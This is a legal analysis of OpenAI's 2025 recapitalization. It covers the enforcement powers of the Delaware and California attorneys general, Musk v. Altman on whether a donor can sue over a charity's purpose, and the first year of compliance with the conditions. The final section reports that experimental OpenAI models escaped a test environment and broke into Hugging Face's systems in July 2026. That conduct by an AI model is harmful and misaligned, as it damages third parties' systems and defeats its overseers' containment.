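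The Delaware attorney general's most reliable claim is for breach of fiduciary duty, which does not depend on the statement's legal form. As the representative of the foundation's beneficiaries, she can sue its directors in the Court of Chancery and use a broken commitment as evidence. Not For Private Gain described two situations in which an attorney general might do this. The foundation's directors might appoint or keep company directors who undermine the mission, or the Safety and Security Committee might allow the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

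Both claims would be difficult to prove, because the business judgment rule would normally protect the directors. The Delaware statement makes them easier to prove by adding specific duties whose breach the rule does not excuse as easily. A board may have a good reason for approving a risky model, but it is hard to think of one for letting the committee's chair join the company's board.

The mission-only rule is in the company's charter, and stockholders, including the foundation, can generally sue directors who break a charter. If the foundation neither sued nor replaced the directors responsible, Jennings could also argue that the foundation's board had neglected its duty. This would challenge the company's decision only indirectly, but she would not need to own any shares.

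Jennings said after the deal that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public".

### What the terms leave out

The attorney general has a right to 21 days' notice of each transaction, after which the foundation can go ahead unless a court stops it. Nothing in the agreement gives the attorney general the power to veto a transaction, although paragraph 20 refers to the office's costs of "making the determination", as if it had to approve each one.

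The list of events that require notice is also shorter than the list of actions that need the foundation's approval. The foundation could approve new governance guidelines for the company, or a sale of material assets that did not amount to a change of control, without giving 21 days' notice. Paragraph 11 requires advance notice of a change in the Safety and Security Committee's authority but does not specify how long in advance.

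More surprisingly, the conditions do not clearly prevent the foundation from later amending its own purpose. Paragraph 3 keeps the foundation's mission in place "as of the Recapitalization", and paragraph 19 requires notice only of changes to the company's mission. The foundation's board would still have to comply with the law on change of purpose, including *Queen of Angels* to the extent that a Delaware court gave it weight. But the attorney general might learn about the amendment only after the board had adopted it.

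Neither list includes the foundation's ordinary shares, so under these terms the foundation could sell them all without notifying either attorney general. The company could also issue new ordinary shares that reduced the foundation's percentage, as long as the new shares carried no vote in the election of directors. Leaving the foundation free to sell has good reasons behind it, since a charity with nearly all its wealth in one company is taking a large risk, and the proceeds would remain charitable assets. But a sale at a low price to someone connected with the directors would be a serious breach, and a notice requirement would have been a small burden on the foundation.

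No term sets a minimum level of grants. Taylor announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks, but he gave no timetable, and it is not in the California agreement. Private foundations are expected to pay out 5% of their assets a year, which would have been $6.5 billion on the stake's value of $130 billion at closing. The attorneys general may have thought that a required payout would force the foundation to sell shares too quickly. Even so, after California's experience with Blue Cross, a low minimum that rose over several years would have been a sensible precaution.

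### If the foundation proposed to give up control

The Class N shares are the most important thing the terms protect, but paragraph 2 leaves the decision whether to relinquish them, "if ever", to the foundation's own board. Suppose that in March 2027, shortly before a stock market listing, the board proposes to exchange its Class N shares for a larger number of ordinary ones.

The foundation probably owes California notice of a surrender of the Class N shares. It might argue otherwise, because paragraph 19 mentions a change of control and amendments to the charter but not a surrender of the shares. But the shares give the foundation control, so surrendering them is a change of control on any natural reading. If the foundation sends a notice at 6 p.m. on Friday 5 March, the notice counts as filed on Monday 8 March because it arrives after 5 p.m. The foundation may then consent on 29 March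 at the earliest.

The attorney general's office should first check whether the notice is complete. The office can reject the notice if, for example, it omits the financial advice the foundation received. If the foundation supplies the advice on 25 March, the 21-day period restarts and ends on 15 April. In the meantime, the office can hire an investment bank and AI safety experts at the foundation's expense, and use its statutory powers to question directors under oath. Delaware would receive a similar notice and could share the work.

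Both offices would then probably negotiate. They might ask the foundation to keep a veto over unsafe releases, or to let directors with no seat on the company's board decide. If the talks failed, California could ask the San Francisco court to block the exchange, citing paragraph 5, which requires the foundation's directors to act in support of the mission, and paragraph 6, which requires the foundation to carry out its charitable purpose.

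OpenAI's best defence would be paragraph 2, in which California agreed that the decision was the board's to make. The attorney general could reply that paragraph 2 gives the board the decision but does not excuse a breach of the directors' duties in making it. That is the better reading, because otherwise paragraph 5 would have no effect on the most important decision the board could make.

Delaware could sue at the same time in the Court of Chancery. If most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, *Oberly* would probably require them to prove that the exchange was entirely fair. The attorney general could also argue, as *Not for Private Gain* did against the original restructuring plan, that giving up control would threaten the charitable purpose whatever the price. The foundation's board might answer that the extra money would do more for humanity than control it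 seldom used, and the result could depend on how often the foundation had used its control.

The attorneys general would need to act before the exchange closed, because a court would be very unlikely to reverse it once the public had bought shares in the listing. Most of the terms on control would also end. Paragraphs 2 and 7 apply only while the foundation holds Class N shares. After the exchange, the company could change its mission without the foundation's consent, and therefore without notice to California. The Safety and Security Committee's power to halt releases comes from a separate contract and might survive, but the foundation would no longer choose the company's directors.

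### Overlapping boards and a part-time committee

The most common criticism of the terms in October and November 2025 was that the same people would sit on both boards. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here", in an article LAist ran as *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Orson Aguilar, from the same coalition of California nonprofits, said the nonprofit was still under the influence of the company it was supposed to oversee. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman.

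Not For Private Gain argued that if most of the foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the company, their power to appoint its board through the Class N shares mostly protects them from its large shareholders. The group cited a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against Musk's takeover bid. Founders often use shares with such rights to keep control of their companies, so the Class N shares could protect either the mission or the management, depending on who votes them.

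OpenAI says the overlap between the two boards helps "to avoid fragmented governance" and lets the mission and commercial success advance together. Two hostile boards could indeed paralyse the company, and foundation directors who attend the company's meetings will know more about its plans. But directors who are responsible for the company's commercial success are badly placed to notice when it conflicts with the mission. Moving one more director off the company's board would help only slightly, because on a foundation board of eight, six would still serve on both.

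Robert Weissman of Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, calling the foundation's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but because that attempt failed, the episode supports his conclusion better than OpenAI's.

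The other main objection concerned the Safety and Security Committee. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the committee needed more independence. Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors to supervise thousands of employees without full-time staff and expert advisers of their own. In an interview, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who co-wrote that statement, doubted that the committee's members would have the nerve to block a product worth billions. The support that paragraph 13 promises could solve the staffing problem if the foundation asked for it, but it would not make the members more willing to block a product.

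Some observers were more positive. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, thought the terms provided for a "pretty active role" for the committee, though he wanted to know who would be on it. Mowshowitz, who had called the financial terms a theft, was "reasonably happy" with the terms on control, provided someone upheld them. Not For Private Gain still described the restructuring as contrary to OpenAI's mission, but a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan.

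The attorneys general answered the critics mainly by promising to be vigilant. Bonta said his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings spoke of their continuing duty to hold it accountable. These promises do not explain why they accepted so much overlap. They may have been unable to get stronger terms, or may have thought the duties in paragraph 5 made separate boards unnecessary.

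Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to test whether those duties had any effect by requiring the committee to record its reasons at the time of each important safety decision, such as the release of a model. The California agreement does not require this, but the attorney general could ask for these records at the regular meetings or demand them under the state's charity statute. Directors who had to write down why they approved a release would find it harder to invent a safety reason for it later.

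## Musk v. Altman: whether a donor can enforce a charity's purpose

An attorney general can collect OpenAI's records, hold regular meetings with its staff and still decide not to sue. Nobody will then enforce the foundation's purpose unless someone else can sue. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was one of its largest early donors, tried to enforce it in *Musk v. Altman*. He sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a broader one in the federal court in Oakland in August. He lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. But before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor in his position had standing, which the traditional rule would have denied him.

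### Why courts restrict private suits

Donors have some advantages over attorneys general as enforcers. They know what the charity told them when it asked for money, and a rich donor can pay for a case that would exhaust the resources of most state charity offices. Private suits can also reveal facts that a regulator keeps confidential. Neither attorney general published the profit caps that OpenAI's recapitalization replaced, but some of them appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, which Gonzalez Rogers issued on 15 January 2026. An OpenAI witness had testified that the 2019 company's cap was "north of $250 billion". Microsoft could take out up to $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment. The last cap was to grow by 20% a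 year from January 2025. Growing caps support OpenAI's side of the argument about price, because they left less for the nonprofit.

Courts restrict these suits because a charity may have thousands of donors, each with a different idea of its purpose, and must use charitable money to defend itself. A donor has also given the property away, usually in return for a tax deduction, and may care more about a grudge or a business interest than about the public. In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court wanted to protect charities from "harassing litigation", but it let the college's minority trustees sue because trustees are few and are responsible for running the charity.

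California also lets a private person ask the attorney general for "relator" status, which is permission to sue in the attorney general's name and under the office's supervision. The relator pays for the case, and the attorney general can refuse anyone whose aims seem suspect.

### The gifts and their alleged terms

Musk gave about $38 million, more than a quarter of the $133.2 million that OpenAI received in donations from 2016 to 2020. He paid $5 million every three months in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent until September 2020. The money went first through YC.org, a charity that accepted gifts for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption, and then through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity.

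Musk claimed that he gave OpenAI the money on the terms that it would remain a nonprofit and that its technology would be open source. If so, the gifts were a charitable trust within the larger charity, and OpenAI had broken the trust's terms by building a closed, profit-making business.

The judge applied a three-part test from an earlier California case. To create a charitable trust, the settlor (the person creating it) must show an intention to do so, and the trust must have property and a charitable purpose. OpenAI focused on the purpose, arguing that Musk had supported its work in general and had never specified a narrower purpose.

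Musk's best evidence dated from the autumn of 2017, when the founders were arguing about how to raise more money. In September he told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Sam Altman answered the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, sent a similar assurance. But in private notes from that November, Brockman wrote that he and a colleague wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a social mission. He wrote that if they made the change three months after declaring their commitment, "then it was a lie".

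These notes damage Brockman's credibility. They are weaker evidence of a trust, because Musk had already given much of the money by then, and a promise made after a gift can't show what the donor intended when he gave it. The promises could matter for the rent Musk paid later.

### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Musk first asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to block OpenAI's planned conversion until the trial. To get such an order, a plaintiff normally has to show a likelihood of winning, a risk of harm that money can't repair, a favourable balance of hardships and a benefit to the public. She refused in March 2025. She thought the founders' emails suggested that a charitable trust existed, but there was also evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit, so she called the question a "toss-up".

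The judge added that if a trust did exist, preventing a breach of it would be in the public interest, and she offered an early trial. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, accepted, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In a footnote, she had found Musk's standing sufficient for the time being, so some commentators seem to have misread her when they thought her real doubt was about standing and that she was inviting the attorneys general to bring the claim.

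Two months later OpenAI dropped the plan Musk had wanted her to stop, and the nonprofit kept control of the business. This made the dispute less urgent but did not end it, because Musk also objected to OpenAI's conduct since 2019.

### Donor standing under *Holt* and *L.B. Research*

OpenAI asked the judge in October 2025 to decide the case without a trial, arguing among other things that donors cannot enforce a charitable trust. The disagreement was over which of two editions of the same legal summary to follow. Section 391 of the 1959 *Restatement (Second) of Trusts* allowed the attorney general, a co-trustee or a person with a "special interest" to sue, but not the settlor. Section 94 of the 2012 *Restatement (Third)* added the settlor.

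*Holt* adopted the second edition's special-interest rule into California law in 1964. The plaintiffs were trustees, but Justice Roger Traynor remarked in passing that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable purposes also have an interest in them.

A California appeal court went further in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005). A donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to support basic research. If UCLA broke the conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. The donor complained that UCLA had never appointed anyone qualified. The court let the donor sue, holding that the attorney general's power to enforce the gift did not take away the donor's own power to do so "in this type of case".

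Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk could sue both as a settlor and as someone with a special interest. California courts had followed the second *Restatement* for decades, and in her view they now looked to the third to update it. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) replied that no California court had adopted the new rule for donors. It argued that a donor needs a "reversionary interest", a right to get the property back if the charity breaks the terms, and Musk had said he had none. OpenAI said the donor in *L.B. Research* had one.

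The judge had the better reading of *L.B. Research*. If UCLA had lost the gift, the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor, so the donor's right to sue can't have depended on getting it back. Her use of the third *Restatement* is easier to attack, since its drafters acknowledged that letting settlors sue departed from traditional doctrine. The California decision she relied on most, from 2022, was about possible beneficiaries of a trust, not a donor. She also did not discuss *Patton v. Sherwood* (2007), in which another California appeal court called it well established that a settlor with no reversionary interest cannot enforce a charitable trust. A federal judge applying state law is supposed to follow the state's highest court, so another judge could reasonably wait for the California Supreme Court to accept the change.

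In a footnote to the order, the judge applied section 5142 of California's Corporations Code to OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware. The section lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, including the state's attorney general. OpenAI said no court had ever applied it to a corporation formed elsewhere. The judge did so because OpenAI had gathered its charitable assets in California, had its main office there and had allegedly broken its duties there. If other courts accept this reasoning, the attorney general could use the section against charities that are based in California but incorporated in another state.

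### Gifts through donor-advised funds

OpenAI's second argument on standing was that Musk had not made the donations. Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org owned the money when they passed it on, and they were free to ignore his advice. He got his tax deduction because he had given up control of the money. OpenAI argued that if anyone had created a trust, it was the three intermediaries.

It relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), in which a donor sued his donor-advised fund for charging excessive fees. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that he had no standing because the fees had not taken away any right he still had. Gonzalez Rogers thought Musk's case was different. He was suing the charity that received the money for breaking the terms of the gift, and he had used the one right he kept, to advise the funds where to send the money. Nothing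 indicated that any intermediary had failed to pass it on as he asked. She was also concerned that, under the opposite rule, only the attorney general could enforce a great many charitable gifts.

Her practical point is strong because so much giving now takes this route, including the stock that Anthropic's employees have pledged. But she did not fully explain how the terms came to bind the money. If Fidelity owned the money and sent it to OpenAI without conditions, Musk's earlier conversations with the founders could restrict the gift only if OpenAI had agreed to terms with Musk and then taken the money from Fidelity. That is possible, but a donor would need good evidence of the agreement.

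### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's best argument on the merits was that the gifts were unrestricted. Under the third *Restatement*, a gift for a charity's general purposes does not create a separate trust. OpenAI's tax filings and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts in the relevant years, and Musk had access to them and never objected. OpenAI also said that every term his lawyers could identify was already in its certificate or its public statements.

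The judge answered that a gift to a hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though research is part of what such a hospital does. The comparison doesn't quite work, because a hospital also treats patients and trains nurses, so the donor has restricted how the money can be used. A condition that OpenAI remain what it already is adds no such restriction. The open-source term is a better candidate for creating a trust, because the commitment in OpenAI's certificate was so loosely worded that a firm promise to Musk would have added something. Whether he got one was a question for the trial.

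OpenAI's lawyers quoted the rule behind *Queen of Angels*, that a charity's declared purposes bind all its assets, to show that Musk's money was subject to the same limits as everyone else's. Under that rule, the attorney general can enforce those limits whether or not any donor made a special agreement, so OpenAI's position on this point would not have defeated an attorney general's claim.

In April 2020 OpenAI changed the promise in its certificate from seeking to "open source" its technology to seeking to "distribute" it. Musk kept paying the rent for another five months. OpenAI could cite this as evidence that open source was not a condition of his gifts, but only if he knew about the amendment.

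The defendants also cited Musk's own proposals. While the founders were discussing how to pay for AGI, he suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". According to the Daily Journal, he also testified that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of the equity. A jury could infer that he objected more to losing the business than to its existence. But during the 2017 talks he had insisted that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". A donor who once considered another structure can still hold a charity to the one it promised him.

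OpenAI also told the court that the suit came from "a frustrated commercial competitor". Musk owns a rival AI company, xAI, and had bid for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. Two of his companies are suing OpenAI in a separate antitrust case that goes to trial in Texas in March 2027, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. In the charity case, he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman, change OpenAI's structure, and award damages that he said should go to the nonprofit (Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026)). The damages would not have enriched him directly, but the other remedies would have disrupted his main competitor. He changed his demands just before the trial, and OpenAI (2026) complained that he had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued until then.

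A plaintiff's bad motive does not defeat a valid claim, and motive is not part of the special-interest test for standing. But bad motives are still a reason to be wary of letting any donor with standing decide which remedies to seek on the public's behalf.

### What the attorneys general did

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, filed a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets someone who is not a party to a case offer information or arguments. She told the judge about her review of OpenAI's plans and her authority over them under Delaware law, but did not take either side.

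Musk tried to involve California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in two ways. He named Bonta as a party, and Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, arguing in effect that nobody can force an attorney general to join a lawsuit. Musk also applied for relator status, but the state turned him down, as OpenAI pointed out in its motion.

Bonta may have refused for reasons other than the merits of the claim. He was investigating OpenAI himself, and it would have been strange to let a competitor bidding for the charity's assets sue in the public's name. But because both offices stayed out, the court considered the nonprofit's history only as part of Musk's claim as a donor, which he could lose for reasons that had nothing to do with the public.

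### The verdict of 18 May 2026

Four of Musk's 26 original claims were still set for trial against OpenAI in April 2026, including breach of charitable trust. After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. They served "in an advisory role", according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In federal court, parties have a right to a jury for most claims for money damages, but a judge decides claims that come from the old courts of equity, such as breach of trust. The judge may ask a jury for its opinion on the facts and is free to reject it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's finding the same day and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely (Fortune, 2026).

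A plaintiff had three years to sue after discovering the wrong or learning enough that a reasonable person would investigate. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, so he had to show that he had no good reason for suspicion before August 2021. The parties mostly agreed on the evidence on that point but disagreed about what it meant.

| Date | What Musk knew or did |
|---|---|
| September 2017 | Threatened to stop funding OpenAI. He later testified that he had begun to suspect that year that he was "being swindled" |
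| August 2018 | Received a draft term sheet for the for-profit subsidiary |
| March 2019 | Received a draft announcement of it, and asked OpenAI to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| September 2020 | Wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| August 2021 | Start of the three-year period |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. Musk dated his discovery to this year |
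| August 2024 | Sued in federal court |

Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him only part of what it was doing. In 2019 Altman assured him that investors knew they "should never expect a profit", while the actual cap on profits was more than $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the size of the cap or disclosed that the nonprofit had moved substantially all of its assets to the subsidiary. In January she thought this was enough for reasonable people to disagree, so the case went to trial to decide who was right.

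The verdict is easy to defend. Musk had announced that a company had captured the charity, so he had reason to investigate, and he had the money to do so. But the rule is hard on donors when a charity changes gradually, because they may run out of time to sue before they can prove a breach. If Musk had sued in 2019, OpenAI would have answered that the nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary and that investors' returns were capped. Even the coalition that petitioned Bonta in 2025 conceded that the 2019 transfer was "technically acceptable".

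Time limits are also useful in these cases. Musk's delay made the structure he was attacking much harder to undo fairly, because by 2024 Microsoft and others had invested billions of dollars in it.

The verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jury answered only questions about timing. No court has therefore decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether they carried the terms he described or whether OpenAI broke them. His trial lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that he thought he would have won on breach of trust. Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. The comparison suits the December 2024 plan better than the structure OpenAI adopted, in which the nonprofit still appoints the for-profit company's directors.

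### The appeal

Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, because "creating a precedent to loot charities" would damage giving in America (Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). His loss stands as of early December 2026, with no reported decision on an appeal.

The judge split the case in two, which complicates the timing of any appeal. The second part includes antitrust claims by Musk's side and counterclaims by OpenAI. Appeal courts usually wait until the trial judge has dealt with every claim, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on some of them.

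Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Musk would have difficulty winning on appeal, according to Fortune. Appeal judges decide questions of law afresh, but they overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for clear error, and when Musk should have become suspicious is largely a question of fact. He would do better to argue that the court applied the wrong test for when the limitations period began. Even if he won on that, the likely result would be another trial, where he would still have to prove that the trust existed. OpenAI could also defend its victory by arguing that he never had standing, and the Ninth Circuit could then reject the ruling on standing, which helps other donors most.

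### What other donors can take from it

The case does little to settle whether other donors can enforce a charity's purpose. A trial court's ruling binds no other court, and a federal judge's view of California trust law does not bind California's own judges. Another donor can cite the detailed reasoning in the standing decision, but another judge can decline to follow it. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* treats the verdict as evidence of how difficult it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit governance. That is a fair reading, although a donor who had a written agreement and sued promptly would have avoided most of Musk's problems.

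Suppose a donor wants to give $10 million to a nonprofit AI laboratory on condition that it publishes its models. She should put the condition in a signed agreement and give the money directly rather than through a donor-advised fund, which generally won't attach binding conditions for a donor. The agreement should name another charity, perhaps a university, to receive any remaining money if the laboratory stops publishing. That would make her position similar to that of the donor in *L.B. Research*, whose standing did not depend on the newer *Restatement*. She should also reserve the right to sue and to see yearly accounts. If the laboratory then announces a closed commercial subsidiary, she should ask questions at once and assume that the three-year deadline to sue has started running. A later step, such as a recapitalization, might count as a new breach with its own deadline, but she shouldn't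 depend on it.

### Whether Musk's delay binds an attorney general

The verdict in Musk's case almost certainly does not prevent an attorney general from suing. The jury decided when Musk should have become suspicious, and a judgment normally binds only the parties to the case. An attorney general represents the public, which did not receive the emails Altman sent Musk. California also gives its attorney general up to ten years after the wrong to recover charitable property, much longer than Musk had. If that period began when the nonprofit moved its assets in 2019, the state could sue over the transfer until 2029.

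Delaware's position is less clear. Its Court of Chancery can refuse a claim because of laches, an unreasonable delay that has harmed the other side. Courts are often reluctant to hold delay against a state that is protecting the public, but in the Kirby case Delaware's Supreme Court thought it was too late to remedy an eleven-year breach of the foundation's certificate.

A more serious obstacle for both states is that their attorneys general agreed in 2025 not to object to the recapitalization. Unless new facts came out, OpenAI would answer a suit over the old transfer by pointing out that the public's representatives had known about the transfer and let the company build on it.

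## The first year under the OpenAI conditions

The attorneys general have more freedom to act on OpenAI's conduct since October 2025, because they agreed only not to object to the recapitalization. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both states had opened investigations by early November, and on 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group.

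A coalition of critics that had written to Bonta in May published *OpenAI Report Card* in October 2026 to mark the first anniversary of the California agreement. It is a campaign document, and its sources do not fully support several of its claims, but it collects most of the accusations against OpenAI.

### A second director outside the company's board

The easiest condition to check gave the foundation a year to have a second director with no seat on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card* coalition calls the appointment the bare minimum and suspects it was a public relations move, since it followed the uproar over Hugging Face.

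Christiano is the kind of newcomer the Not For Private Gain coalition had wanted. The wording of the California agreement arguably requires someone who was already a director when OpenAI signed it, and he was not. But even the coalition accepts that he satisfies the condition, and an attorney general would gain little by insisting on the narrower reading.

The overlap between the boards has hardly changed. Before July 2026, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. Two executives from banking and finance, David Vélez and Robin Vince, then joined both boards. Counting Christiano, who sits only on the foundation's board, nine of the foundation's eleven directors (82%) now sit on both. If Vélez and Vince had joined only the foundation's board, the overlap would be seven of eleven (64%).

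The coalition overlooks a legal benefit of Christiano's appointment. Until September, Zico Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, and Delaware's statute requires an independent committee of two for most deals with a controlling stockholder. If the company now proposes, for example, an exchange of the Class N shares, the foundation can send the proposal to Kolter and Christiano, as long as neither has a financial interest in the outcome. This gives the foundation a better way to make such a decision and its board better protection in court.

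### The public report, meetings and notices

The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, so on the natural reading the first was due by the end of October 2026. Not For Private Gain discussed this requirement in a September review of OpenAI's compliance and linked it to a wider need for transparency, because much of the information an outsider would need is not public. A useful report would list the releases the Safety and Security Committee reviewed, identify any it delayed or changed, and state how often OpenAI lost control of a model during testing.

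By October 2026 Bonta's office could have held two meetings with the foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee and four with the company's senior staff. The agreement only requires these people to be available, so OpenAI has not broken it if the office never asked to meet. Outsiders cannot check whether this part of the agreement is being followed, because neither side has to publish the meeting dates or the notices that OpenAI must send before certain changes. In September Bonta said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. That suggests the office had good access early on, although in its lawsuit the office describes a much less cooperative company.

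Not For Private Gain gave the foundation some credit for making progress on its philanthropy, "if perhaps slowly", but was more worried about oversight. It saw early signs that the foundation was not supervising the company as closely as the agreements intended, and that it might lack the staff and access to do so.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee clearly has the power to halt a release, but the models in the Hugging Face incident were experimental, and OpenAI had not released them. To stop the tests, the committee would have had to rely on its vaguer authority to oversee development.

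The committee can also require safety measures under paragraph 11 of the California agreement. In August OpenAI said it was setting up more isolated test environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The committee could have ordered all of these changes, but OpenAI presented them as the company's own, so it is unclear whether the committee ordered them, approved them or heard about them afterwards. If the committee did use its powers, OpenAI has a good reason to say so, because that would be its best answer to critics who call the foundation's control illusory.

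The coalition writes that the agreement requires the foundation to "properly staff and resource" the committee, but the agreement contains no such term. It only entitles the foundation to the company's help on request. If the committee is short of staff, the attorneys general are partly at fault for accepting those terms.

The coalition also writes that OpenAI has dissolved four internal safety "systems" since it changed its mission wording in the restructuring. It later lists these as four teams closed over roughly two years, but OpenAI closed two of them, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring. The later closures are more relevant, particularly that of the Preparedness team, which the coalition dates to just before the Hugging Face incident. A safety committee ought to have reviewed that decision, though OpenAI could argue that how it organises its staff is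 not a "safety and security issue" under the agreement.

Part-time directors also depend on others to tell them about problems. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of them had been the contact for outside reviewers of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. A company can reasonably punish leaks, but the committee should find out whether the dismissals have made other employees afraid to report failures.

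### Did OpenAI drop safety from its mission?

The coalition's claim that OpenAI "quietly dropped" safety from the nonprofit's mission is based on the nonprofit's tax returns, which must briefly describe its mission or most significant activities. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, collected the wording for 2016 to 2024. He points out that the wording has legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. Fortune (2026) counted six changes in nine returns and found that the last change removed every reference to safety. An earlier return referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The newest gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

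However, the charity's legal purpose is the one in its certificate of incorporation, and paragraph 3 of the California agreement refers to the mission "currently codified" there. In October 2025, the Delaware Department of Justice described the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of artificial general intelligence. The department presumably took those words from the certificate. If so, OpenAI removed safety from a summary on a tax form but not from its legal purpose, and the coalition's claim is wrong as worded.

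OpenAI can also reply that the short version was not new. OpenAI (2025) gave the mission in the same words in its letter to Bonta that May, while he was still reviewing its plans. The rule in the company's charter that only the mission counts in safety decisions also matters far more than whether a tax form includes an adverb.

An attorney general could still use OpenAI's earlier tax returns as evidence of its charitable purpose. In *Queen of Angels*, the court considered how the hospital had described itself to the tax authorities when determining the corporation's purpose. A later return cannot release assets that the charity already held. The deletion of the words about financial return arguably reflects the changes of 2025 better than the deletion of "safely" does, because OpenAI removed the caps on investors' profits that year.

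### Directors' interests in suppliers and partners

The other main dispute is about business that OpenAI does with companies in which its leaders have a personal stake. Drawing largely on evidence from *Musk v. Altman*, the *OpenAI Report Card* coalition lists three examples:

- Cerebras, a chip company, signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the California agreement. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all own shares in it.
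- Helion Energy, which is trying to generate power from nuclear fusion, has been in talks to sell electricity to OpenAI. Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion.
- Sierra, an AI company, is one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". Its chief executive is Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board.

Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that another request went to Bonta from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that regards the Cerebras contract as further evidence that OpenAI has abandoned its philanthropic mission. The coalition says Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are worth more than $2 billion in total. It adds that a US House committee has opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into Altman's dealings.

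The coalition calls this a pattern of self-dealing, but a stake in a supplier does not prove a breach, because disinterested approval or fair terms can protect the contract. OpenAI could also argue that few companies sell the chips and power it needs, and that Altman has invested in so many technology companies that some overlap was inevitable. It would help to know who negotiated and approved the Cerebras contract and what other suppliers would have charged. The California agreement requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies, but it does not describe them or require OpenAI to disclose how it applied them.

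Charity law applies to these contracts only indirectly, because the buyer is the company, not the foundation. If the company overpaid Cerebras by 5%, or $1 billion, the foundation would bear about $260 million of the loss through its 26% of the shares. Its directors would have a duty to respond, and those who sit on both boards could hardly claim not to have known about a contract of that size.

The coalition's examples are unlikely to put OpenAI in breach of the condition that most of the company's directors be independent. Of the nine people who sit on both boards, the examples involve only Altman, D'Angelo and Taylor. Even if none of the three counted as independent, the other six could still make up a majority.

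### Delaware's subpoena and California's lawsuit

*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware's Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The power Jennings used determines what she can do with the answers. Under consumer protection law, she could ask what OpenAI had told its customers about safety. As the representative of the foundation's beneficiaries, she could also ask what the foundation's directors knew about the tests and whether they tried to make the tests safer. Her office may not strictly separate the two subjects, since her director of fraud and consumer protection took part in the 2025 negotiations.

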